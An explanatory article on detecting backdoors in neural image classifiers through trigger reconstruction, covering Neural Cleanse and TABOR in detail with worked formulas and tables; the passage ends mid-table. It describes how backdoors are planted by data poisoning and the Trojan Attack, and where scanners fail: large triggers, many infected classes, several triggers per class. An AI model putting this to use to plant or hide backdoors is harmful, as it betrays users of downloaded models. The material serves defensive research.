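# Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS and GangSweep: finding neural-network backdoors by reconstructing their triggers

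## Backdoors, triggers and what a scanner is given

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained or written into the model and that appears only when an input carries a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the network does the job its user expects. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". In 2019 and 2020, several groups published methods for inspecting a trained image classifier for backdoors, including *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) and *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020). All four try to reconstruct an unseen trigger from the trained model and some clean images, which is called trigger inversion or trigger reverse engineering.

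The danger comes from how people obtain models. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many users hand the training to a cloud provider or download a finished model and adapt it, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pointed out in *BadNets* (2017). Either way, someone else has controlled the weights. The concern has lasted beyond the small image classifiers of those years. In a 2025 presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev warned that open models make backdoor poisoning possible.

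### A traffic-sign classifier with a hidden rule

Wang and colleagues trained a small network to sort 32-by-32-pixel pictures of German road signs into 43 classes. Before training, they pasted a 4-by-4-pixel white square, the trigger, into the bottom right corner of some training images and relabeled those images as one randomly chosen class, the target class. The trained network put 97.40% of test images with the square into the target class, a percentage called the attack success rate. It classified 96.51% of images without the square correctly, compared with 96.83% for a network trained the same way on untouched data.

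Those figures correspond to the two conditions that Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, set for a successful backdoor. Write F for an honestly trained classifier, F* for the backdoored one and t for the target class. Then:

- accuracy of F* on clean images ≈ accuracy of F on clean images;
- attack success rate = share of triggered images x′ with F*(x′) = t, which must be high.

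The second calculation leaves out images that belong to class t anyway, since they would count as successes even if the trigger did nothing.

Some backdoors have more than one target class. Gu and colleagues also trained a digit classifier to output the next digit up whenever the trigger was present, and it did so on more than 99% of triggered images. The four scanners mainly address the simpler case in the road-sign example, where the trigger makes the model classify images from many classes as one target class.

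An adversarial example can cause the same wrong answer without any change to the model. The attacker computes a small change to one image that pushes it over the boundary between two classes. The same change normally fails on a different image. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor exists only because somebody altered the weights.

A universal adversarial patch, a pattern that fools an unmodified model on many images, resembles a backdoor trigger. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call it a "ghost" backdoor. They note that an attacker can choose any trigger, whereas the form of a universal patch depends on the model, and that triggers usually succeed more often. Both differences are hard to tell from a pattern that a search has found in a network of unknown history. Trigger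 inversion is therefore prone to false alarms from natural triggers, which are patterns that send most inputs to one class although nobody planted them.

Ordinary mislabelling is easier to distinguish from a backdoor because it involves no trigger. In an example from Wang and colleagues, someone labels photographs of Barack Obama as "Bill Gates", and the network learns to make that error whenever it is given a picture of Obama. Conventional data poisoning also causes errors without a trigger. According to Gao and colleagues, it lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which a user can notice.

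### BadNets and the Trojan Attack

Researchers first tested trigger inversion on two kinds of backdoored model. In the first, now usually called BadNets, the attacker poisons the training data, as in the road-sign example. Training then rewards the model both for classifying clean images correctly and for assigning stamped images to the target class.

Gu and colleagues showed that a physical object can also trigger a backdoor. They built a detector for US traffic signs that classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits when the picture included a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the last convolutional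 layer of a network with a yellow-square trigger that became active only when the trigger was present, and ABS relies on a similar observation.

The backdoor also survived partial retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those bearing the trigger. When the original US network was clean, the trigger reduced accuracy much less, from 72.7% to 70.2%. A user who downloads a backdoored model and adapts it with clean data may therefore still end up with a backdoor.

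The second kind, the Trojan Attack, comes from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. They started with a trained model and had no access to its training data. They built a trigger that strongly activated a few chosen neurons, then retrained part of the network to connect those neurons to the target class. The attack added an average of 2.35% to the test error across five networks, including ones for face recognition, speech recognition and driving.

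In the BadNets models of Wang and colleagues, the trigger was a plain white square covering about 1% of the image. They also tested two face-recognition models from the Trojan Attack, each with 2,622 classes, whose triggers covered 7% of the image and succeeded 99.9% and 97.6% of the time. These larger triggers give a weaker signal to a method that expects triggers to be small.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss both. A buyer would naturally test the model on labelled images kept back from training. In the road-sign example, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, or about 40 pictures in a test set of some 12,600, and the buyer has no clean version of the model for comparison. Sometimes accuracy does not fall at all. Gu and colleagues' digit classifier, whose backdoor made it answer with the next digit up, had an error rate of 0.48% on clean images, against 0.50% for the same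 classifier without the backdoor. A larger clean test set would not help, because none of its images would contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is hopeless too. Even a tester who knew the size and position of the square would face around 10¹¹⁵ possible colourings of its 16 pixels, and very few of them are close to plain white.

### What the scanner has and lacks

The person scanning a model has the trained network, some correctly labelled clean images and a computer able to run the network many times. The methods differ in which images they need and how many. Neural Cleanse used the training set in its main experiments, but reports that test images work about as well. TABOR assumes that the user has test images drawn from the same distribution as the training data. GangSweep needs a small validation set, and ABS can work with a single image per class.

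It is less clear how much access a scanner needs to the inside of the network. ABS needs the whole model because it changes the activations of individual neurons. Guo and colleagues state that a TABOR user sees only the output probabilities and does not know the weights. But TABOR searches for triggers by gradient descent, and the gradients are usually computed by backpropagation, which requires the weights. Their description of TABOR as suitable for black-box models therefore deserves some caution.

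The scanner is not given the trigger, the target class, the poisoned data or any other details of the attack. It also has no information about whether a backdoor exists or how the attacker planted it. In federated learning, where many clients train one model together, the coordinator faces the same uncertainty each time the model changes.

A scanner has to make assumptions about what it isn't given. Neural Cleanse assumes that most classes are free of backdoors, so an infected class stands out. TABOR looks only for geometric shapes and common symbols near the corner of the image, on the reasoning that a trigger in the middle would hide the object and attract attention. ABS assumes that each target class has one trigger and that a single neuron can set off the backdoor. GangSweep allows for several triggers in one model. Such assumptions narrow the search, but the scanner may miss a backdoor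 that violates them.

### Searching over the input while the weights stay fixed

All four methods use the same basic procedure as ordinary training. During training, a program feeds images to the network and scores its answers with a loss function, which returns a large number when the answers are wrong. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process.

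In trigger inversion the suspect network's weights stay frozen and the input changes instead. In the simplest version, the search picks a class t and looks for a pattern δ that minimises

L(δ) = average, over the clean images x, of ℓ( f(x with δ applied), t )

Here f gives the frozen network's probabilities for all classes, and ℓ is small when class t has a high probability. A common choice for ℓ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of t. If the network gives t a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6; at 0.99 it is about 0.01. Each step replaces δ with

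δ − η · ∂L/∂δ

where η is a small step size and ∂L/∂δ records how the loss responds to every pixel of the pattern.

On the road-sign network, the search might start from random specks laid over a batch of clean signs. If t is the true target class, brightening a pixel in the bottom right corner tends to raise the probability of t for nearly every sign in the batch, so the next step brightens it further. Unlike the construction of an adversarial example, the search averages over images, so it favours changes that work for all signs over changes that work for one particular stop sign. Because nobody knows the target class in advance, a scan has to repeat the search for each of the 43 classes.

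Every one of the 43 searches returns something. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, points where no small change lowers the loss, and Guo and colleagues stress that the search will settle in one of them for any class of any model, clean or not. A high success rate proves little by itself, because covering the whole picture with a photograph of a 60 km/h sign will also make the network classify it as "60 km/h", which is correct. The output of a search is therefore only a candidate trigger, and a further test must determine whether it reflects a planted backdoor.

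The methods differ in what they adjust and what they optimise for. Neural Cleanse and TABOR adjust a mask, which determines which pixels change and how strongly, together with a pattern of colours. ABS also adjusts a mask and colours, but it optimises for strong activation of one suspected neuron instead of a high probability for one class. GangSweep trains a second network, a generator, to produce a change for each image. The gradient passes through the frozen suspect model and updates the generator's weights.

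### Three questions and four methods

A scan can try to determine whether a model has a backdoor, which class the backdoor targets and what the trigger looks like. It can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Guo and colleagues count it as a false alarm when the scan accepts any candidate trigger for a clean model. If the model does have a backdoor, the scan may correctly flag it but name the wrong class, because the search found a convincing pattern for a class the backdoor doesn't target. Or it may name the right class but return a pattern that hardly overlaps with the planted trigger. A detection rate alone does not distinguish these outcomes.

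A user needs only the first answer to reject a suspicious model, but the second and third can help repair it. Wang and colleagues argue that rejection is often impractical, because the user may have an unusual task, depend on one supplier's base model or lack the data to train a replacement. Repair is then the remaining option. The user can stamp the reconstructed trigger on clean images, keep the images' correct labels and retrain the network to ignore the trigger.

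To check for a backdoor, Neural Cleanse, TABOR and GangSweep compare a model's classes with one another, using an anomaly index that measures how far a class's score lies from the median of all classes. ABS compares neurons instead.

| Method | What it searches for | What it needs | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues | For each class, the smallest mask and pattern that send nearly all clean images there | Trained model; a set of clean labelled images | Flags a class whose mask is unusually small (anomaly index above 2) |
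| TABOR, by Guo and colleagues | A mask and pattern for each class, with four penalties on implausible triggers | Trained model; clean test images | Outlier test on a new quality score instead of mask size |
| ABS, by Liu and colleagues | Single neurons that raise one class's output on every image, then a trigger that activates them | Trained model, including its inner neurons; at least one clean image per class | Flags a model if a reconstructed trigger succeeds on held-back images far more often than triggers built from random neurons |
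| GangSweep, by Zhu and colleagues | For each class, a generator that produces a perturbation for any image | Trained model; a small clean validation set | Checks whether perturbations made for one image work on at least 90% of others, then requires an anomaly index above 2 |

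## Neural Cleanse: finding the smallest trigger for each class

Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger for every class of every model, so a scanner needs a way to tell planted triggers from the rest. Neural Cleanse uses the trigger's size. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign nearly all clean images to that class. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

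### Why a planted trigger makes one class easy to reach

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three classes, A, B and C, arranged along a line. In a clean model, a change that turns every image into an A must be large enough to move the most distant C across B's region. In a model with a backdoor targeting A, the trigger adds a second direction, and an image needs to move only a short distance in that direction to reach A, wherever on the line it started. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut.

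Write |T| for the size of the trigger and δ(t) for the size of the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to the target class t. If the trigger works on every image, it is itself a change of that kind, and the smallest one cannot be larger:

δ(t) ≤ |T|

This follows from the definitions. Detection also requires that

|T| ≪ δ(i) for every uninfected class i

and this is an assumption about attackers and networks. Attackers have a reason to keep triggers small, since a large one is easy to notice. Moving all images into an uninfected class should normally require repainting a good part of the picture. But an attacker may accept a large trigger, and a clean class may happen to have a small natural trigger. The first inequality is also only approximate in practice, because the real triggers in these experiments succeeded on 97% to 99.9% of images and not on all of them.

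*Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), a dissertation by one of the Neural Cleanse authors, describes two failed attempts the group made to find backdoors inside the network before it tried comparing trigger sizes. In one, the researchers switched off the neurons that were least active on clean images, hoping that the backdoor depended on them. Switching off 78.1% of the neurons in the road-sign model's second-to-last layer reduced accuracy to 60.4%, but the trigger still worked more than 82.3% of the time.

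In the other attempt, the researchers examined the gradients of the last layer's weights, computed on clean images only. They expected the weights feeding the target class to have the largest gradients. This held for a digit classifier but not for the road-sign model, where the trigger worked by lowering the scores of the other classes. A search over inputs avoids this problem because it measures how much an image has to change, without assuming how the backdoor works inside the network.

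### Searching for a mask and a pattern

A candidate trigger in Neural Cleanse has two parts. The pattern Δ is a full-size picture that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how far the pattern replaces the original image there. The program stamps the trigger on an image x with the formula

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

and applies it separately to each pixel and colour channel. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 100 and the pattern has 255 at that point. With m = 0 the pixel stays at 100, with m = 1 it becomes 255, and with m = 0.2 it becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. All three colour channels of a pixel share one mask value.

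The size of the trigger is the L1 norm of the mask, written |m|, which is the sum of the mask's values. The white square on the road signs has a mask of 1 on 16 pixels and 0 on the other 1,008, so its norm is 16. The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied used only the values 0 and 1, but the search also allows values in between because gradient descent works by changing values in small steps. As a result, the norm does not always equal the number of changed pixels. A faint change with m = 0.1 on 160 pixels also has a norm of 16.

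For each class t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average, over the clean images x, of ℓ( f(x′), t ) + λ·|m|

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of the basic search. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets how heavily. The program minimises the sum with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.

The search works only if λ is neither too large nor too small. For a 32-by-32-pixel image with λ = 0.001, a mask that covers the whole image adds about 1.02 to the loss and a 16-pixel square adds 0.016, so shrinking the mask lowers the loss as long as the network still predicts t. With λ = 1, the same square would add 16. Leaving the image unchanged would give a lower loss, since the cross-entropy is only 6.9 even when t has a probability of one in a thousand. The search would then return an almost empty mask that triggers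 nothing. With λ = 0, the loss would not penalize large masks.

The right value differs between models and classes, so the program adjusts it during the search to keep more than 99% of the clean images in class t. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the code that carries out the search, implements the adjustment as follows, with the default settings:

1. λ starts at 0, so the search first finds any trigger that works, however large.
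2. After ten steps in a row with a success rate of at least 99%, λ takes a small starting value and the mask begins to shrink.
3. Each further run of ten such steps multiplies λ by 1.5.
4. Ten steps in a row below 99% divide λ by about 1.8, which gives the search room to recover.

The program keeps the smallest mask from any step that reached 99%. If no step did, it keeps the last mask, so every class gets a norm even when the search fails to find a working trigger. Wang and colleagues report that detection was not sensitive to the exact threshold.

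Because the adjustment drives every class to the same success rate, that rate carries little information. In tests on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) found that Neural Cleanse produced triggers with success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored models. Only the size of the mask can then distinguish them, and the search may not find the smallest mask. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) found smaller triggers with a method that adjusts pixels directly.

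### Deciding when a mask is too small

The search produces one mask norm for each class. No fixed cutoff could work for all models, because a mask can cover far more pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph than in a 28-by-28 image of a digit. Neural Cleanse therefore compares each norm with those of the other classes in the same model.

They measure the typical spread with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To compute it, take the median of the norms, calculate how far each norm lies from that median, ignoring the sign, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is then

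anomaly index = | norm − median | / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant converts the MAD into a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 gives one standard deviation. If the norms are normally distributed, an index of 2 therefore means a norm is roughly two standard deviations from the median.

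Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. A class with an unusually large norm is hard to reach, so it isn't suspicious.

Suppose the trigger norms for a ten-class model are 60, 62, 55, 70, 65, 58, 66, 61, 64 and 15. Their median is 61.5. The distances from the median are 1.5, 0.5, 6.5, 8.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 46.5, and the median of these distances, the MAD, is 3.5. The last class has an index of 46.5 / (1.4826 × 3.5), or about 9, which is far above the threshold, while the class with a norm of 55 has an index of about 1.3.

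The standard deviation would give a weaker signal than the MAD, because the outlier inflates it. In the example, the last class lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. If the ninth class also had a norm of 15, both infected classes would lie only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of 2 would miss them, while their anomaly index would still be about 6. Leys, Ley and Klein (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, recommended the MAD to psychologists over the usual rule based on the mean and standard deviation.

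Wang and colleagues describe an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier. This means that under a normal distribution, fewer than 5% of values lie that far from the median. The probability that a flagged class has a backdoor is different because it also depends on how common backdoors are and how many classes the scan has compared.

The comparison needs a reasonable number of classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that with only two classes, the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, because both norms lie equally far from their median and the MAD equals that distance. Neural Cleanse can therefore never flag a two-class model.

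### Six backdoored models and their clean counterparts

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They built four of them by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data in the manner of BadNets, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger:

- MNIST, which recognises ten handwritten digits;
- GTSRB, the road-sign model with 43 classes;
- YouTube Face, which recognises 1,283 people;
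- PubFig, which recognises 65 public figures and which the authors adapted from a larger face-recognition network by retraining its last four layers.

The other two were Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, the face-recognition models from the Trojan Attack. The first has a square trigger, and the second has a trigger made of text and a symbol.

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In every backdoored model, the infected class had the smallest norm. In a second scan, which used half of the test images instead of the training set, every backdoored model was again above 3 and every clean one below 2.

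The backdoored and clean models separate completely, but the sample is small. The two Trojan models started out as the same network, so the comparison includes only five different clean models. Even if 45% of clean models set off a false alarm, all five would pass about one time in twenty. The backdoors were also similar to one another, each with one small, fixed trigger for one class.

The method was less precise about which class was infected. It singled out the right class in four models, but it also flagged one uninfected class in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless, because the extra classes are easier to reach than most and the warning may be useful. Repairing them along with the infected class lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a list of 24 people is of little use to somebody who wants to know which one the attacker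 targeted, even if the smallest norm happens to belong to the right class.

The number of classes may explain many of these flags. If the norms of uninfected classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the median by chance. That is about 29 of YouTube Face's 1,282 uninfected classes, close to the 23 that the method flagged. This estimate is not from the paper.

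However, the normal assumption cannot be quite right. It also predicts about 29 flagged classes for the clean YouTube Face model, which had none. Under the same assumption, a clean model with 43 independent classes would have at least one flagged class 63% of the time, but the clean road-sign model had none. The real norms evidently have a thinner lower tail in some models than in others, so a threshold of 2 does not correspond to a fixed rate of false alarms.

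Yao acknowledges that users may have to recalibrate the threshold for a new system. Lowering it can catch more backdoors, but *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) found that a lower threshold also produced an appreciable number of false detections on clean models. Qiu and colleagues found that the gap between clean and backdoored models narrowed in deeper networks.

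### How closely the reconstructed triggers match the real ones

On the whole, the reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the real ones, with success rates above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0%. This is unsurprising, since the search optimises for success. Their resemblance to the attacker's triggers differed greatly between the two kinds of attack. The table shows the size of each trigger and the overlap between the neurons that the real and reconstructed triggers activate most strongly. An overlap of 1 means the two sets of neurons are identical.

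| Model | Norm of the real trigger | Norm of the reconstructed trigger | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and looked roughly like it, but some pixels were missing, and in the colour models many were not white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The network may never have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, so a slightly different pattern can work better. The penalty on the mask also removes every pixel that is not necessary for the backdoor to work, which shrank the PubFig trigger to less than a third of its original size.

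In the Trojan models, the reconstructed triggers appeared elsewhere in the image and looked nothing like the real ones. They were also about 11 times smaller for the square trigger and 6 times smaller for the watermark. The Neural Cleanse paper attributes this to the Trojan Attack's focus on a few chosen neurons. Retraining also affects other neurons, so many different patterns can set off the backdoor. Neural Cleanse returns the smallest pattern it can find, which may not be the attacker's.

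The original Trojan triggers were large, but they left a much smaller shortcut in the network. This helped detection because the anomaly index depends on the size of the shortcut. The size of a planted trigger is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest change that moves inputs into the target class.

To see whether the reconstructed trigger had the same effect inside the network as the real one, Neural Cleanse examined the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger. The backdoor still worked when the rest were silenced. In the road-sign model, the average activation of these neurons was 43 on clean images, 304 with the real trigger and 270 with the reconstructed one. In Trojan Square, the averages were 2.1, 17.1 and 8.1, so the reconstructed trigger activated these neurons only about half as strongly as the real one.

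The overlap figures in the table come from a stricter test that compares the top 1% of neurons for each of the two triggers. Each figure is the number of neurons the sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the sets are the same size, the two triggers share about 94% of their top neurons in the road-sign model, but only about 20% in the Trojan models.

The difference affects how well triggered images can be filtered out. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects an image if it strongly activates the neurons associated with the reconstructed trigger. When set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

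### Removing the backdoor

The researchers also used the reconstructed triggers to repair the models, and unlearning worked better than pruning. To unlearn a trigger, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training data, or all of it for the small PubFig set, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of these images, kept the correct labels and retrained the network for one pass through the set. The success rate of the real trigger fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. On road signs it fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, while accuracy dropped from 96.51% to 92.91%, the largest loss of any model. Accuracy in Trojan Square rose from 70.8% to 79.2%, because the attack had damaged the network. Retraining on clean images alone left the trigger working at least 93% of the time in the BadNets models, but cut its success to 10.91% and 0% in the Trojan models. Pruning sets the output of the neurons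 that respond most to the reconstructed trigger to zero. In the last convolutional layer of the BadNets models, pruning at most 8% of neurons was enough to bring the success rate below 1%, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 percentage points. In Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the success of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, so the model would have seemed largely repaired to a user who could test only with that trigger, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

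### Stress tests

In the main experiments, each model had one small trigger that made it classify images of any class as a single target class, which suited the method's assumptions. Wang and colleagues then changed these conditions one at a time.

A trigger with irregular colours might be harder for gradient descent to reconstruct. However, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoors in all four BadNets models when their white-square triggers were replaced with squares of randomly coloured pixels. Unlearning reduced the success rate of these triggers to below 4.2%. Triangles and checkerboards on road signs caused no difficulty either. These results fit the shortcut argument, because the method makes no assumption about a trigger's shape or colour.

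A large trigger weakens the argument because |T| may no longer be small compared with the changes that uninfected classes need. On road signs, the researchers enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 by 16 (25%), and the norm of the reconstructed trigger grew as the square did. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the norm was no longer distinguishable from those of uninfected classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

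Neural Cleanse found triggers covering up to 39% of the image in YouTube Face, but only up to 18% in MNIST. The paper's explanation is that a model with more classes generally needs larger changes to move all images into an uninfected class, so a larger planted trigger can still stand out. The two models also differ in architecture and in the kind of image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes. Yao names large triggers as a limitation of the method because they violate its basic intuition.

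The anomaly index assumes that most classes are clean. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would avoid planting many backdoors in one model because it risks discovery, but they tested this case anyway. They gave each infected class its own trigger with its own colours. The digit, road-sign and PubFig models could learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy. In the YouTube Face model, the triggers' average success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of classes were infected.

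Detection failed well before all the classes were infected:

| Model | Classes | Most infected classes at which detection still worked |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 (18.6%) |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 (36.9%) |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 (29.2%) |

The way the MAD is calculated explains the failure. Changing more of the ten invented norms to 15, starting from the end of the list, lowers the index of the infected classes from about 9 with one infected class to 6.1 with two, 4.6 with three, 2.5 with four and 0.67 with five. With five, small norms are as common as large ones, and the median lies halfway between the two groups.

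The searches still worked. In the road-sign model, every infected class had a smaller norm than every uninfected class, and the reconstructed triggers looked like the real ones, so a person who inspected them could have noticed the backdoors that the outlier test missed. Unlearning doesn't depend on the outlier test either, because a cautious user can apply it to every class without deciding which ones are infected. When all 43 classes had backdoors, unlearning every class lowered the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

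**Several triggers for one class.** The search returns one mask per class. If two triggers lead to the same class, the size penalty favours a mask that contains only the smaller one. Neural Cleanse tests this on a road-sign model trained with nine white squares as triggers, one in each corner, one on each edge and one in the centre, all with the same target class. Each square triggered that class more than 90% of the time.

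A single cycle of scanning and unlearning flagged the model correctly but found and removed only one of the nine square triggers. After three cycles, all nine had success rates below 5%. The same procedure reduced the rates to below 1% in MNIST, 5% in YouTube Face and 4% in PubFig. The squares had the same shape and colour, which may have helped the model to unlearn several per cycle. Triggers that differ more from one another could need more cycles. Trigger inversion in general still has difficulty with several triggers for one class, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoor detection.

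Source-specific backdoors respond to the trigger only in images from certain classes. For example, a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed limits but have no effect on other signs. The standard search averages over images of all classes, so it has to find a pattern that also makes the model classify the other signs as speed limits. The resulting mask can be as large as the mask for a clean class.

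Wang and colleagues propose searching each pair of classes separately. To test the pair "stop sign to speed limit", the program would use only images of stop signs and look for the smallest trigger that turns them into speed limits. It would then compare the trigger norms for all pairs and flag the unusually small ones. When Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor for one pair of MNIST digits, the modified method detected and removed it.

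That is a single experiment on the paper's smallest task, which has ten classes and therefore 90 ordered pairs to search. The road-sign model has 1,806 pairs, and YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million. Neural Cleanse suggests that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra work from a factor of N, the number of classes, to a factor of log N, but leaves a detailed evaluation to future work. A longer list of norms is also more likely to contain an outlier by chance. Under the same normal assumption as before, a threshold of 2 would wrongly flag about two of the 90 digit pairs and about 41 of the 1,806 road-sign pairs.

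## TABOR: penalising triggers that look wrong

Neural Cleanse uses mask size to distinguish a planted trigger from the other patterns its searches return. TABOR, which Guo and colleagues released in August 2019, also searches for a mask and a pattern for each class. It also penalises patterns an attacker would be unlikely to plant, and its outlier test replaces mask size with a broader score.

### What the unwanted patterns look like

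Guo and colleagues call a candidate trigger from a backdoored model incorrect if it leads to an uninfected class or hardly overlaps with the planted trigger. To learn what incorrect triggers and the false alarms of clean models have in common, they trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, ran the search on both and inspected the results. They found four faults:

- Some patterns consisted of specks scattered across the image.
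- Some were far too large, and these usually did not overlap with the planted trigger.
- Some were compact and of a plausible size but covered the sign itself.
- Some lay over the planted trigger but included extra pixels around it.

A pattern with extra pixels makes the reconstruction less exact, but the scan still identifies the right class. Guo and colleagues regard the other patterns as natural triggers because some of them made the model misclassify images.

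Two models are little evidence for general rules. The paper's stated objective for this test also lacks Neural Cleanse's penalty on mask size, which may explain why some patterns grew so large.

### Four penalties

TABOR turns each fault into a term that raises the loss. For each class t, the program minimises

average, over the clean images x, of ℓ( f(x′), t ) + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄

where x′ is again the image with the candidate trigger stamped on it. The penalty on size is

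R₁ = λ₁·E(m) + λ₂·E(Δ′), with Δ′ = (1 − m)·Δ

E stands for the elastic net, which adds the L1 norm to the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. For a solid 4-by-4 square, it equals 16 + 4 = 20. The elastic net alone does not favour solid masks. A faint mask of 0.1 on 160 pixels has the same L1 norm as the square, but its elastic net is only about 17.3. Δ′ contains the pattern's colours outside the mask. These colours have no effect on the image where the mask is 0, so the λ₂ term mostly removes unused colours from the pattern.

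The penalty on scattered patterns is

R₂ = λ₃·s(m) + λ₄·s(Δ′)

The program calculates s by taking the difference between each pixel and its right-hand neighbour, and between each pixel and the one below, then squaring these differences and adding them up. Only the edges of a solid shape contribute. A 4-by-4 square in the corner of the image has s = 8, because two of its sides lie on the border. The same square in the middle has s = 16, and 16 isolated pixels have s = 64. The penalty therefore favours corners slightly, although the formula has no term for position.

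To discourage patterns that cover the main object, TABOR adds

R₃ = λ₅·ℓ( f((1 − m)·x), y )

where y is the correct class of x. The program sets the masked pixels to zero and checks whether the network still recognises the image. If the mask lies over the number on a speed-limit sign, the network can no longer read the sign and the loss rises. A mask over a patch of sky costs almost nothing.

The last penalty checks whether the trigger alone is enough to produce the target class:

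R₄ = λ₆·ℓ( f(m·Δ), t )

Guo and colleagues took this idea from methods for explaining a network's answers, which look for the smallest set of pixels that leads to the same answer. In a triggered image, those pixels should be the trigger. The researchers first considered a separate procedure that would stamp the candidate trigger on many images, find the important pixels in each and keep the ones that most images had in common. To simplify the computation, they built the check into the search and used the mask itself as the set of important pixels. Applying the mask to a stamped image gives

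m·x′ = m(1 − m)·x + m²·Δ

which reduces to m·Δ if every mask value is 0 or 1. During the search the values can lie in between. At m = 0.5, a quarter of the original pixel remains, and R₄ ignores it.

The size penalty is needed to remove surplus pixels, because a trigger surrounded by harmless extra pixels will usually still produce class t and so satisfy R₄. The penalties also make up for one another's gaps in other cases. For example, a photograph of a 60 km/h sign that fills the whole picture satisfies R₄ perfectly, but R₃ penalises it because nothing remains of the original sign.

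### Adjusting six weights together

The weights λ₁ to λ₆ start at small values, so the penalties have little influence at first. The program finds a candidate trigger, stamps it on clean images and measures the fraction that the network misclassifies. If that fraction reaches a set threshold, the program multiplies all six weights by a fixed factor; otherwise it divides them by that factor. It repeats this until the penalty terms change by no more than a small tolerance.

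Neural Cleanse adjusts its single weight in much the same way. TABOR's six weights, however, all rise and fall by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay constant. The starting values therefore determine how much a compact shape counts relative to a small size, and the schedule cannot correct a poor choice.

### A score that replaces mask size

The penalties make bad patterns less likely but cannot rule them out. TABOR therefore gives each class's candidate trigger a score and applies the median-based outlier test of Neural Cleanse to the scores:

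A = log( n / d² ) + log( s / (d(d − 1)) ) − log(a_att) − log(a_crop) − log(a_exp)

Here n is the number of pixels in the trigger, s measures how scattered they are and d is the width of the image in pixels. The three accuracies correspond to the loss terms of the search: a_att is the attack success rate, a_crop is the share of images the network classifies correctly with the trigger area blanked out, and a_exp is its accuracy when given only the important pixels. A low score indicates a planted trigger.

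The table gives the scores of four patterns in a 32-by-32 image, using natural logarithms and assuming that all three accuracies equal 1. The isolated pixels do not touch each other or the border.

| Pattern | n | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 square in a corner | 16 | 8 | −9.0 |
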